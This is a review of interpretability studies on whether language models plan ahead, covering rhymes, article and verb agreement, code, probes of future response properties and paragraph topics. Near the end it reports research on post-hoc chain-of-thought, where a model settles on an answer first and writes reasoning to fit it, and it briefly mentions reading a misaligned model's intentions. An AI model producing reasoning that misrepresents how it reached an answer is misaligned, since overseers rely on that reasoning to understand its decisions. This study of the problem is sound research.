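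The first version of the paper called this position the planning site and presented it as a replication. Jacopin corrected the claim in a July 2026 revision, after further experiments found that the same intervention at the line break has no causal effect in these models. The paper now uses the term "commitment site". The correction agrees with what Ma and Rui found in the smallest Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models.

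Jacopin uses the Greek term prolepsis, "a taking beforehand", for a broader pattern in which a model commits to an answer in early layers, attention heads carry it forward, and no later layer corrects it. "Early" here refers to depth within a forward pass, so a model could follow this pattern and still not choose its rhyme until it is about to generate the rhyming word.

To test whether the commitment can be reversed, Jacopin injected a contradictory feature into layers 23 to 25 of Gemma's 26 layers, at up to twice the strength of the original, and the output did not change. In a second test, on factual questions in Llama, replacing the subject's hidden states with those of another subject changed 22.5% of answers when done in the first four layers and none of 596 when done in the last four. By the last layers, though, attention has probably already moved the fact to the position that produces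 the answer, so a change at the subject would come too late even if the model could still revise its answer. Jacopin concedes that later layers may generally refine a strong prediction without reversing it, in which case no special mechanism would be keeping the commitment in place.

The paper's proposed minimum depth is even less secure. In Llama, which has 16 layers, rhyming words appear in the middle layers and then fade, while in Gemma they persist to the output. Jacopin hypothesizes from this that a model can search for a rhyme within 16 layers but needs more to commit to one. The comparison includes only one model with 16 layers and one with more, and the two also differ in training data and design. Jacopin also tested Gemma with groups of layers skipped, but used only ten couplets per condition, and Gemma rhymed in only two of the ten with no layers skipped.

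Jacopin also tried six other methods in Gemma 2 2B, including steering vectors and patching, and none produced the target rhyme. Jacopin originally concluded that planning is visible only with cross-layer transcoders, but the revised paper limits this claim to the six methods tested. Results from the other papers suggest that these methods failed because of where they were applied. Jacopin intervened at the end of the prompt, whereas Ma and Rui patched the word that ends the first line and changed the rhyme 59% of the time in a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

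### A sound or a word?

If a model had planned "trick", it should be possible to change the plan to "stick" without changing the rhyme. Most of the experiments above can't show this, because they move the output from one rhyme family to another.

Maar and colleagues tested steering within a rhyme family, using "night" and "light". They had Claude write 20 couplets ending in each word and kept only the first lines that led the model under test to end with that word at least 80% of the time, which left a handful. They computed a steering vector from these at the line break, applied it to the line "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight", and sampled 500 endings. Steering changed the probability of a particular word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B, less than steering between families does. The researchers suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge in larger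 models. This evidence is limited to one test line and a handful of examples, but the difference between the models is consistent with the line-break results, where Gemma 3 27B also comes closest to Haiku.

The feature-level evidence from the smaller models concerns rhyme sounds. Maar and colleagues found a sparse-autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 9B that is active on words that rhyme with "night". It is also active on the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second, when the rhyme is already complete. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on the rhyming words but not at the line break, which fits the failure of steering there. When the researchers steered Gemma on a line ending in "weep", using the difference between the "-ight" feature and one for "-eep", 832 of 1,000 completions ended in an "-ight" rhyme.

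Maar et al. and Hanna and Ameisen both count this as forward planning, since their definitions do not require the planned item to be a word. But at "brick", the model has already read the word that ends in "-ick", and it could have learned to represent that ending without anticipating anything. The representation is stronger evidence of planning when it appears at the line break, and only before a line that needs a rhyme, as in Gemma 2 9B.

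### When the rhyme enters the line

Hanna and Ameisen traced how Qwen3 gets from the first line of a couplet to the rhyme. They had Qwen3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, to avoid couplets the models might have memorised, and had the smaller models complete them. For each model, they built attribution graphs for up to 100 couplets that rhymed. One couplet completed by the 14B model was "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

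The larger models show little sign of a plan when they begin the second line. Partway through, features appear that are usually active a few tokens before the end of a line of poetry. These cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line, where other features mark the line ending. The heads carry the "-ayed" sound forward, and it stays active until the model writes "laid". Another set of features then ends the line.

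To test this account, they changed the features at each step, using only couplets that rhymed without intervention. When they strongly suppressed the features that mark the end of the first line, the share of rhymes fell below 20% in every model except the smallest, which already rhymed rarely, and the text stayed fluent. Suppressing the features for an approaching line ending had a similar effect. Activating those features early made the models rhyme more than two tokens early and sometimes produce several rhymes in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". The researchers also found the five heads in each model whose attention to the first line depended most on these features, and redirected that attention to the start of the text. This made rhymes much less frequent, but had a smaller effect than suppressing the features.

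In Gemma 2 9B, the rhyme takes effect in a similar place. Maar and colleagues steered at the line break and looked for points in the second line where the prediction changed most. They analysed four couplets in detail:

| First line ends in | Second line up to the change | Without steering | With steering | Effect carried by two heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brick | And stood for years, enduring | every trick | sun and rain | 89% |
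| pain | Now he's laid upon the floor, | in vain | quite sick | 59% |
| wing | Soaring above | where true joy will sing | bathed in golden light | 93% |
| height | Echoing whispers of legends, though the | day and the night | the ages they sing | 66% |

The last column comes from a patching test. The researchers ran Gemma without steering, but gave two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, the outputs they had produced with steering. They measured the difference between the scores of the competing next tokens, such as "sun" and "every", and calculated

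share carried = (difference with patched heads − difference without steering) / (difference with full steering − difference without steering).

For the brick couplet this is (4.61 + 2.60) / (5.48 + 2.60), or 89%. The two heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break throughout the second line, but they affect the prediction appreciably only at some positions, usually towards the end. They read the rhyme back out, unlike the five heads in Gemma 3 27B, which write it into the line break.

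The four couplets are too few to show how often two heads are enough, and the researchers chose positions around the middle of the line where steering had a large effect. Still, in the brick couplet Gemma wrote the same five words for both rhymes, and the two versions differed only after "enduring", with two or three words left. This could happen if the model looked back for a rhyme only when it needed one, or if it had stored a rhyme from the start but did not need it to choose the earlier words.

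### Do the words before the rhyme prepare for it?

The two papers disagree about backward planning. Maar and colleagues report it in all 23 models and call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present in models with one billion parameters or more. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen3 models plan forward but not backward when they complete couplets. Both teams studied the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen3, so a difference in models can't explain the disagreement.

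Both teams also found that steering changes the words leading up to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen counted how many tokens a steered line shares with the original before the two diverge. In the 8B and 14B models, steered lines diverged sooner than lines resampled at random. Maar and colleagues counted the tokens in the second line where steering changes the most probable next token, or changes the prediction by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of more than 1. Both counts tended to be higher in larger and in instruction-tuned models. It is still an open question whether the new words suit the new rhyme better than the old ones would have.

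Maar and colleagues hid the first line and had the model fill in the last word of the second. All the models produced the original rhyme more often after the line written for it than after lines written for other rhymes. When the line had been steered toward a new rhyme, the models produced that rhyme about as often as they produced the original rhyme after unsteered lines.

Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering in place and had the model complete two versions of the second line, each missing its last word. The model had written one without steering, for the original rhyme, and the other while steered towards the new rhyme. If the steered line prepared for the new rhyme, the model should reach that rhyme more often from it, but it did so about equally often from both. When they turned the steering off and gave the model the steered line, it still returned to the original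 rhyme almost 60% of the time. The 14B model rhymes about that often under ordinary conditions, so the steered line did little to prevent the original rhyme.

Their test could miss real preparation. The steering pushes the model towards the new rhyme in both versions, and the score counts only whether the last word rhymes, not whether it makes sense, so "a testament to stick" counts as a complete success. A line that leads naturally to "rain" would score the same as one that doesn't, provided both end with a rhyme. If the steering also left some of the old rhyme in place, as the incomplete set of features suggests, the model may have written its steered lines partly for the old rhyme.

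The test that hides the first line has the opposite weakness. Hiding that line removes the pressure to rhyme, so even a slight tendency in the remaining words counts as evidence of planning, though several things other than a word chosen in advance could cause it.

A model can set up a rhyming last phrase even if it looks back for the rhyme sound only shortly before the end of the line. Nearly any model would complete "Soaring above bathed in a golden" with "light", but Gemma could have retrieved the "-ight" sound a few tokens before the end and then written words that lead to "light". The line would pass the test even though Gemma had no plan when it began the line.

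The model also determines where the line ends. Suppose it writes without preparing for the rhyme, but the rhyme sound makes a rhyming word slightly more likely at every step. It will tend to write one wherever it happens to fit and then end the line there. Deleting that word leaves a line that suits the rhyme, because the model ended the line where a rhyme fit. This possibility is realistic because Maar and colleagues saw some rhymes arrive before the line would naturally end.

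Subject matter may also contribute. Many words that rhyme with "night" concern light and darkness, so a first line that ends in "night" may lead to a second line about the moon, which can easily end in "light" or "bright". The steered lines are a partial control, because steering changes the rhyme but leaves the subject of the first line the same. But the steering vector is an average over lines about subjects that those rhymes suggest, so it could encode subject as well as sound.

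Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the measures. One test detects whether the words before the rhyme favour it at all. The other detects whether those words make the rhyme easier to produce when the model is already under pressure to rhyme. Preparation that spans a short phrase would pass the first test and could easily fail the second.

Hanna and Ameisen also found signs of such short-range preparation. In a small minority of Qwen3 14B's couplets, the graph contained a feature for a particular word, such as "night", before the model wrote "in the night". These features represent words, not only sounds, and tend to occur where the rhyme needs some setting up. The 8B and 14B models also did slightly better than the smaller ones on the test of whether steered lines suit the new rhyme. The researchers think local planning may be starting to emerge at this size but regard the evidence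 as uncertain.

Cutting the line earlier would help to separate a planned phrase from a planned line. Both papers cut it just before the last word, where a model that had looked back at the first line only a few tokens earlier would already have adapted its wording. If Gemma 2 9B selected "trick" before it wrote "And", then "And stood for years," should lead to "-ick" words more often than chance, with the first line hidden and the line length fixed. If it looked back only when it reached "enduring", those four words should favour no rhyme.

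## Does planning occur in ordinary sentences, answers and code?

Ordinary grammar makes some words depend on later ones. Hanna and Ameisen used three such cases to look for planning in the five Qwen3 models they had tested on couplets. In each case, the model must choose between two forms of a short word, and the next word determines which is correct.

| Task | Prompt | Correct continuation | Prompts |
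|---|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | Someone who handles financial records is | an accountant | 353 need "a", 105 need "an" |
| "is" or "are" | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is 1 | 360, most of which need "are" |
| "el" or "la" (Spanish for "the") | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es (the sea animal with eight tentacles is) | el pulpo (the octopus) | 223 need "el", 188 need "la" |

All five models wrote "a" in more than 80% of the sentences that needed it, but the two smallest (0.6B and 1.7B parameters) also wrote "a" in every sentence that needed "an". The 4B model got more of the "an" sentences right, the 8B model more still, and only the 14B model passed 80%. The results for verbs were similar. Every model did well on "are", but the two smallest failed on "is", the 4B model scored just below chance on it, and the 8B and 14B models always got it right.

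The small models could work out the answer but did not use it to choose the verb. Every model gave the right number when Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct verb. The smaller models still gave the right number after the wrong verb, producing sentences such as "there are 1 dog".

After a wrong verb, the 14B model and a larger 32B model often changed the number to fit instead, tending to write "1" after "is" whatever the sum was. In these models, a verb already in the text can override a number worked out in advance.

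### Removing and strengthening the planned word

In the 14B model's attribution graph for the accountant sentence, features for accounting drive features that promote "accountant", which in turn drive features that promote the article "an". The accounting features respond to the word in many kinds of text, not only when the model is about to write it.

To test this on many sentences, Hanna and Ameisen used a program to find the planned-word features. A feature qualified if it was active at "is" and either promoted the expected noun (or its first letters) or had that noun in five of the ten texts that activated it most. They then removed these features in sentences a model had got right, and multiplied their activations by five in sentences it had got wrong.

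Removing the features made "an" less likely, and multiplying them made it much more likely, including in the 4B and 8B models, which often fail to produce "an" on their own. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a". Removing randomly chosen features occasionally did some harm, but multiplying them did not help.

The difference between the articles makes sense because "a" is the default. Removing "bookkeeper" doesn't change the article, while "accountant" has to override the default. The graphs also fit this explanation, since more of the influence on the output passes through the planned-word features when a model gets "an" right than when it gets it wrong. The default also limits the finding, because a correct "a" doesn't show whether the model had represented a noun at all, and "a" is the right article in about three quarters of the sentences.

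The same features suggest why mid-sized models fail. When the 4B and 8B models failed to produce "an", they had far fewer planned-word features active than when they got it right. The 14B model had many active in both cases, so its remaining errors probably arise later, when it uses the planned noun to choose the article.

### Two simpler explanations

The accountant feature's direction might happen to lie close to the row for "an" in the output matrix. Strengthening the feature would then raise the score of "an" directly, without the model using the noun to choose the article. Kim and Lee's experiment on articles left the same possibility open.

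Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planned-word features while holding all the model's other features at their original values, so that only the direct path to the output could have an effect. Removing the planned-word features did less harm than before, and multiplying them lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. Most of the original effect must therefore pass through other features, such as those that promote "a" or "an".

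They also strengthened planned-word features in unrelated children's stories. The models often went on to write the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it, which is further evidence that the features promote an article only when the sentence already needs one.

Alternatively, the model might treat "an accountant" as a single item spanning several tokens, as it might treat "New York". Writing "an" would then just begin that item. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog", where the model has to calculate the number. There too, removing the features for "1" made "is" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely.

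The reply is good evidence for planning in the number sentences but weaker evidence for planning with articles. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models use different mechanisms for different tasks, so a result about verbs may not apply to articles. In all three tasks, the deciding word also comes immediately after the word that must agree with it. This makes it hard to tell whether the model planned the deciding word or stored the whole phrase, so sentences with several words in between would be a better test.

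### Spanish, Chinese and short phrases in stories

The Spanish results were much weaker. The models usually wrote "el" where it was needed, and "la" became more common with size, but no model wrote "la" in more than 60% of the sentences that needed it. Removing or multiplying the planned-word features had little effect, mainly because few such features were active. Some of the active ones respond to the English word, such as "octopus", which has no grammatical gender, so the model would need a further step to choose "el".

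Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen3 is not very capable in languages other than English and Chinese, so they also tested it in Chinese. Chinese requires a measure word between a number and a noun, much as English uses "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". They wrote ten sentences that call for different measure words, with subjects such as horses, cows and paintings. Then they weakened the features for the planned noun in one sentence and added those from another. The measure word changed to match the added noun in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% in the largest.

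The effect was about half as large with the other features held fixed, so some of it may be direct, perhaps because certain measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. Ten sentences are too few for much confidence, but the result suggests that this kind of preparation occurs outside English too.

All of these tests concern a single word just before the planned one. To look for planning over a short phrase, Hanna and Ameisen took single-word features from their couplet graphs, such as the one for "night", and strengthened them in the openings of children's stories. In one story, the model originally wrote that a girl "saw a cat and started to follow it". With "night" strengthened, it wrote that she "saw a cat in the night". Strengthening "dream" often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream".

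Even in the 14B model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, made sense and had wording adapted to it. This share grew with model size, but the researchers judged the adaptation by hand and describe their uncertainty as "rather high". The test measures whether a model can lead up to a word that researchers have forced on it, so it is weak evidence of how often a model does so unprompted.

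### Steering the answer to a question

Kim and Lee changed the article without checking what happened to the noun, whereas Maar and colleagues measured both the article and the noun. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and had Claude write questions that suggest one noun, as well as neutral questions that either could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" They put two example answers, "a bicycle" and "an airplane", before each question so that the models would reply in the same form.

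They computed steering vectors from 13 questions for each noun and added them at a single token near the end of a new question. The last word of the question usually worked best, but the question mark worked best for the Llama and Qwen3 models on neutral questions and for one Qwen3 model on suggestive ones. The best layer was always a middle layer.

In all 23 models, steering made the target noun more common and shifted the articles to match, towards "an" for "elephant" and "a" for "whale". Steering worked well on neutral questions. On questions that strongly suggested the other noun, the target noun remained much rarer than in answers to questions that suggested it. Maar and colleagues infer that the planned answer is spread over several positions and layers, so a change at one of them affects only part of it.

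Every pair in this design contains one noun that takes "a" and one that takes "an", so the steering vector contains any difference between the articles as well as the difference between the nouns. A vector that only pushed the model towards "an" could therefore change both words, even if it carried no information about the nouns. When answering the question about endangered mammals, the model could no longer write "whale" after "an" and might well write "elephant". Steering from "elephant" to "owl" would avoid this problem, because only the noun should change.

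Maar and colleagues addressed this objection in a smaller test of verbs with Gemma 3 27B. One question was "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", and the model had to complete an answer that began "Now there". They used 40 questions whose answer is 1 and 40 whose answer is 3, held out ten of each for testing, and steered at the question mark. Without steering, the model was almost always right.

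| Original answer | Steered towards | Verb changed | Number changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "are 3" | 52.8% | 0% |
| 3 | "is 1" | 9.4% | 9.0% |

For the question about keys, steering produced "is" in 93% of answers and "1" in 58%. When the researchers added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1". So the steering must have changed the number in some way other than through the verb, as we would expect if the vector carried a planned answer.

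This control is well designed, but the result is based on very little evidence. If the question about keys was among the ten test questions, it accounts for nearly all of the 9.4%. In the other direction, the verb changed in half the answers but the number never did, which looks more like a push towards "are" than a new planned number. The control would also be less informative in Qwen3 14B, which does tend to write "1" after an inserted "is".

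### Planning and improvising in code

Nainani and colleagues published the earliest of these studies, in August 2025, and examined code as well as a poem. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of the smallest Gemma 2 model, which has two billion parameters. They count a feature for a later word as evidence of planning only if subtracting it changes the next token, changes something between that token and the later word, and removes the later word.

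A model has far too many features to test each one at each token. Nainani and colleagues therefore searched for a small set of features that recovers at least 60% of the model's prediction of one token when all other features are set to zero. This left 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature and position. They kept those that promote a word appearing later in the output, grouped the ones that promote the same word at the same place, and subtracted each group as a whole. When a group met the criteria, they worked backwards to find where the plan first appeared.

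They first tried the couplet about the carrot. The instruction-tuned Gemma continued it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and nothing in the line met the criteria for planning. The features that led to "habit" responded either to fragments of sound or to words about compulsion, such as "must", and those that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last step. The criteria would miss a rhyme that the model had stored but that did not influence the words before it. But features for a stored rhyme should have mattered before the last step, so the model more likely improvised. Jacopin later looked for a planning site at the line break in the same small model and found none, which is consistent with improvisation.

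The code came from MBPP, a collection of 974 simple Python exercises with automatic tests. Nainani and colleagues analysed 60 that the instruction-tuned model solves. They describe three cases of planning in detail:

| Exercise | Token promoted in advance | Where the feature is active | Original code | Code after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort pairs by their second value | "1" | at "sorted" | `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])` | `sorted(marks)` |
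| Find the nth tetrahedral number | "2" | at "find" in the instructions | `(n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) // 6` | `tetrahedral_number(n-1) + 1` |
| Form the largest number from given digits | "sort" | just before the first line of code | starts with `digits.sort()` | starts with `max_num = 0` |

Python counts from zero, so `x[1]` is the second value of a pair. According to Nainani and colleagues, the model writes the comma after `marks` in preparation for that later "1". Without the feature, it closes the bracket instead, so the program sorts by the wrong value. In all three cases, the altered program failed its tests.

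The instruction-tuned model planned in 13 of the 60 exercises and improvised in 11. The other 36 received neither label, and some of these were "can't say" cases. The researchers found no rule for when the model plans. It could switch between planning and improvising on similar exercises, and even from one token to the next.

The criteria may be too easy to meet in code. Closing a bracket early or starting with a different command changes the rest of the program, and the target token will often disappear. Once the next token has changed, the other two conditions therefore add little. The evidence that the model was planning to generate "1" is mostly that the feature promotes that token, but such a feature might also represent something broader, such as sorting by a particular value. A comparison with equally large subtractions of unrelated features, like Hanna and Ameisen's random controls,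 would help settle this.

The tetrahedral case may also be ambiguous under Nainani and colleagues' own rules. They describe the feature as promoting "2", but their appendix lists "1" as the token they steered against, and "1" had already appeared in the code. The "1" in the appendix may only be a slip.

### What instruction tuning changes

The base version of Gemma solved all 11 exercises on which the tuned version improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned version planned. If the six failures had been spread randomly over the 24 exercises, the chance of all six falling among the planning exercises would be about 1%. But the planning exercises may be harder. The tuned version's perfect score is uninformative because the researchers chose exercises that it solves.

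On the tetrahedral numbers, the base version had features for "2", as the tuned version did, but also features for a minus sign, which led it to the wrong formula 1 + 2(n − 1). When Nainani and colleagues subtracted the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct formula. This is rare evidence for competing plans, since the correct plan was already present and the model followed it once the other was removed. On the largest-number exercise, which it also got wrong, the base version represented "max" and never sorted the digits. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning helps a model choose between plans but does not create the ability to plan. However, they studied both versions with features from an autoencoder trained only on the base version, which may fit the tuned version less well.

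The other studies give mixed results on instruction tuning. Maar and colleagues found that steering on neutral questions had a stronger effect in instruction-tuned models. Hanna and Ameisen found that base Qwen3 models chose "an" slightly more reliably than tuned ones, while only tuned models learned to write "is" where the sum required it. They attribute this to the training data, since choosing an article resembles ordinary text and instruction tuning includes a lot of mathematics. If they are right, tuning improves the kinds of preparation its examples require, not planning in general.

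### One ability or many?

The most direct comparison comes from Gemma 2 9B, where Maar and colleagues had already found the two attention heads that bring the rhyme into the second line of a couplet. Those heads contributed little when the model answered questions. For that task, a different head in layer 39 and the last few MLP layers seemed particularly important. They conclude that the two tasks use separate circuits with a similar structure. This is compatible with their claim that implicit planning is universal if "universal" means only that every model they tested does some of it.

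Hanna and Ameisen reach the same conclusion from Qwen3 and call its planning abilities "piecemeal". The 14B model prepares its articles for the words that follow them but seldom prepares a line of verse for its rhyme. They suggest that a model learns each kind of preparation separately, depending on how difficult it is, how often it comes up and how much it lowers the training loss. Articles come up far more often than couplets. The weak Spanish results fit this account, since one general mechanism for agreement should have worked about as well for "la" as for "an". Models also differ on the same task. Ma and Rui found that only Gemma 3 27B used the rhyme information at the line break.

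Some parts do seem to be shared. The features for a planned word are mostly the ones the model uses for that word anywhere, and some serve more than one language. The successful cases also show a similar pattern, in which features for the later word activate features for the word that has to come first. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports some sharing at a more abstract level. It studies whether models represent goals, such as the sub-tasks of a sorting program, and locates "goal heads" in code generation. Reading these heads also gives information outside code, for example about the unstated rule behind a set of examples or the intentions of a misaligned model. A more general component is therefore possible, but being able to read a goal from the same heads in several settings doesn't show that the model uses them to plan in each.

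The evidence suggests that models learn many separate ways of preparing for later tokens, which draw on common representations of words. This evidence comes from a few tasks, mostly in models of 14 billion parameters or fewer, and only the Gemma 2 9B comparison checked whether the components behind one kind of planning also serve another. Larger models may share more components between tasks. To find out, researchers could ablate the components a larger model uses to prepare an article, then test whether it can still prepare a rhyme or a line of code.

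## How far ahead does the preparation reach?

Most of the planned words described so far were a few tokens ahead, or at most a line of verse. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make the much larger claim that a model's hidden states encode properties of its entire response as soon as it has read the prompt. They tested six properties.

| Property | What the model had to do | What the probe predicted |
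|---|---|---|
| Length | answer a general request | number of tokens |
| Reasoning steps | solve a mathematics problem step by step | number of steps |
| Character | continue a story by introducing an animal | which of four animals |
| Final choice | explain briefly, then pick an option | which of five options |
| Answer confidence | analyse and answer a hard question | whether the answer was correct |
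| Factual consistency | discuss a statement, then take a stance | whether the stance matched the facts |

Dong and colleagues used four models with seven or eight billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and had them answer the prompts by always choosing the most probable token. They trained small non-linear probes to predict each property from the hidden states. For length and reasoning steps, the predictions correlated strongly with the true values in the tuned models and more weakly in the base models. For the other four properties, the probes did clearly better than chance in both versions. These probes were less accurate on a different dataset for the same task, but still clearly beat chance.

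Chance is a weak baseline here because the prompt reveals a lot about the response. Anyone who reads a request for a detailed history of Rome can guess that the answer will be long. Hard questions get more wrong answers, so a probe for "answer confidence" may only be detecting how hard the question is. Dong and colleagues note that the information builds up over the layers and take this as evidence against a simple statistical correlation. But at the last token of the prompt, the first layers have gathered little from the earlier text, so even a summary of the question would take several layers to appear. A fairer baseline would be a separate model that makes the same prediction from the prompt.

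The probes may also have used information from the partial responses. To enlarge the dataset, Dong and colleagues cut responses off several tokens before the revealing word and added the hidden states from those points. For the stories, these could include a state from just before the animal appears.

This may also explain another of their results. Probe accuracy at evenly spaced points in a response was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose towards the end. They suggest that models first outline a response, then concentrate on local wording, and finally return to the plan. But the probes may work best at the kinds of positions they were trained on. And a model does not need to copy a plan into every state in the middle of a response, because attention can retrieve it from the prompt later.

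### Testing the animal

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the story task to test whether the model uses the information the probe detects. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story, asked for one more sentence that introduces an animal, and trained a probe to predict the animal from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. They scored the probe with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and would be about 0.25 for random guesses among four equally common animals. For Llama 3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also tested, the score was between 0.6 and 0.7 in every layer but the first. It was close to 0.6 for two of the Qwen3 models and below 0.5 for the rest.

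They then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, and replaced the last token's state in every layer with the state from the other prompt. If that state stored the chosen animal, the swap should have produced the other animal, but it did so in fewer than 10% of cases in every model. In most cases the original animal still appeared, presumably because the model could attend to the original first sentence.

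Hanna and Ameisen also doubt that the responses needed any preparation. One response introduced "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives would suit many other animals, so the model could have chosen "fox" when it reached the noun.

The result doesn't exclude a plan, however. The intervention had more effect in Llama 3 8B than in the other models. The choice could also be spread over several prompt tokens, in which case changing one of them would not be enough. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the representations they found influence what the model writes.

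### The topic of the next paragraph

*ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) looked for information about the next paragraph in Llama 3.2 3B at the paragraph break, a token that has little content of its own, like the line break in a couplet. The paper counts a model as planning at some scale if information about the text at that scale can be decoded before the model writes it. This is the weakest of the four claims.

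One of their two methods extends the transplants in *Future Lens*. They saved the hidden states from every layer at a paragraph break, put them into a text that contained only a start marker and a paragraph break, and let the model write up to 128 tokens. In the other method, they trained a linear map from the hidden states to a vector that summarises the coming paragraph. They then turned this vector into text with SONAR, a separate program that converts text to such vectors and back.

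For comparison, Pochinkov and colleagues had the model continue from the first one, five or ten tokens of the real paragraph, without any transplanted state. They scored each text's similarity to the original, with a maximum score of 1.

| Source of the text | Similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| Empty text, no transplant | 0.20 |
| Transplanted states | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
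| Linear map and SONAR | 0.55 |
| Whole preceding text, written again | 0.82 |

The states at the break are about as useful as seeing the next five tokens. A language model judged the linear map's text to be in the right general domain, or a closer match, 76% of the time, compared with 43% for the transplants. The transplants recovered specific details more often, in 15% of cases compared with 3%, but still fell slightly short of the five-token baseline.

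These comparisons probably overstate how much the model has prepared. Paragraphs in one article usually share a subject, so a state that only encoded "this is an article about Roman roads" would produce text close to the next paragraph. Comparing with another paragraph from the same article would control for this, but comparing with the empty text doesn't. The transplants also include the last layer, which already determines the first token of the new paragraph.

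Pochinkov and colleagues tried to decode an outline of the whole response from the model's state at the line break after the prompt. The decoded outline was at least loosely related in subject to the real one in 61% of cases, but shared even basic details with it in only 24%. The prompts had already given the subject by naming a title and some topics to cover. The researchers conclude that this small model either doesn't plan whole documents or does so in a form that a linear map can't recover.

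They also examined when the next topic appears, this time in Gemma 2 9B. The model wrote pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture, and they transplanted the states of tokens around the break. Over 20 pairs, the resulting text's average similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 for states from before the break, 0.48 for states at the break and 0.65 for states just after it. Pochinkov and colleagues call the model "relatively myopic" because it seems to form its plan for a paragraph only when it reaches the break.

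However, this method would miss a topic that the model had stored for later. A transplanted state makes the model write what comes next, so a state from the middle of a paragraph about blockchain produces more text about blockchain. The low similarity before the break shows that the next topic isn't yet driving the output, but the state might still contain it.

### Measuring the horizon without a probe

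Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compress groups of hidden states into discrete codes instead of training probes. An encoder network turns a group of states into a vector, a second step replaces this vector with the nearest one in a fixed list, and a decoder network tries to rebuild the original states from it. The code is the chosen vector's position in the list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises lists whose vectors are alike or mostly unused.

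The code A summarises all the hidden states for the text so far, in every layer but the last. The code B summarises the last-layer state from which the model later predicts a particular token. They estimate the mutual information I(A; B) from the code counts and divide it by the largest value in the same experiment:

normalised information at distance τ = I(A; B at distance τ) / largest I(A; B) at any distance.

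If this stays high as τ grows, the model's computation before it starts writing shares information with decisions much later in the output. The researchers measured the horizon only on artificial tasks, with small models they trained themselves.

One task was to continue sentences from an artificial grammar, where mostly local rules determine which tokens can come next. The shared information was highest for the next token and fell to about a fifth of that level ten tokens later. A larger model with 300 million parameters showed the same rapid drop.

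The other task was to find a path through a graph. The prompt lists the connections in random order, and the model writes a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal, with two or four nodes in between. Here the shared information did not fall steadily. On the short paths, the computation before the answer shared more information with the second intermediate node than with the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say this resembles working backwards from the goal, but they note that the last intermediate node may be less uncertain because it must connect to the goal.

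They conclude that the horizon depends on the task. This fits the earlier evidence that models learn to prepare where training rewards it, but the measured horizon may reflect only how predictable the later text is. A list of connections leaves few possible paths, so the later nodes are largely determined before the model writes anything. A sentence in the grammar can continue in many ways, and each token the model writes rules some of them out. The text so far can't contain much information about choices that are still open, however much the model prepares.

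### Multi-token training and the paths not taken

The researchers trained a second set of models with extra output heads that predict several future tokens from each position. After training, these models generated text one token at a time like the others. Because the loss on later tokens applies directly to the current state, this training should favour preparation more than ordinary next-token training.

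On the grammar, it made the shared information fall only slightly more slowly. On the long paths, the information spread a little more evenly over the nodes, and accuracy rose from 60% to 85%. The short paths showed no gain. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two kinds of training.

They also asked whether a model represents correct answers that it doesn't give. Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy path that shared no nodes with them. For problems the model solved, they measured how much information its states before the answer shared with the correct path it did not choose. They then divided this by the information those states shared with the decoy.

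| Paths | Training | Unchosen path ÷ decoy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| Short | several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| Long | next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| Long | several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

All the ratios are above 1, so the states distinguish a second correct path from a wrong one. This is some evidence for branch-awareness, but it doesn't show that the model compares the two paths before committing to one. Researchers could begin to test that by suppressing the chosen path, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "rabbit".

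### Answers that come before the reasoning

Developers often have models write out their reasoning before answering, a method called chain of thought. In principle, the answer depends on the reasoning, but a model could also arrive at an answer first and write reasoning to fit it.

Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, given a mathematics problem and a suggested answer, worked backwards from that answer to intermediate steps that would lead to it. For example, if the last step multiplies by 5 and the suggested answer is 4, the previous step has to give 0.8. This is backward planning, although Haiku did not have to choose the goal because the user supplied it.

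Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied cases without a suggested answer. They gave five models of up to nine billion parameters four sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they took the hidden state at the final colon. Their probe is the difference between two averages,

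w = (mean state before "yes" answers) − (mean state before "no" answers),

and it scores a new question by how closely its state points in the direction of w. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. It is 0.5 for a useless probe and 1 for a perfect one. The figures for Gemma 2 9B are typical of the pattern:

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC before reasoning |
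|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
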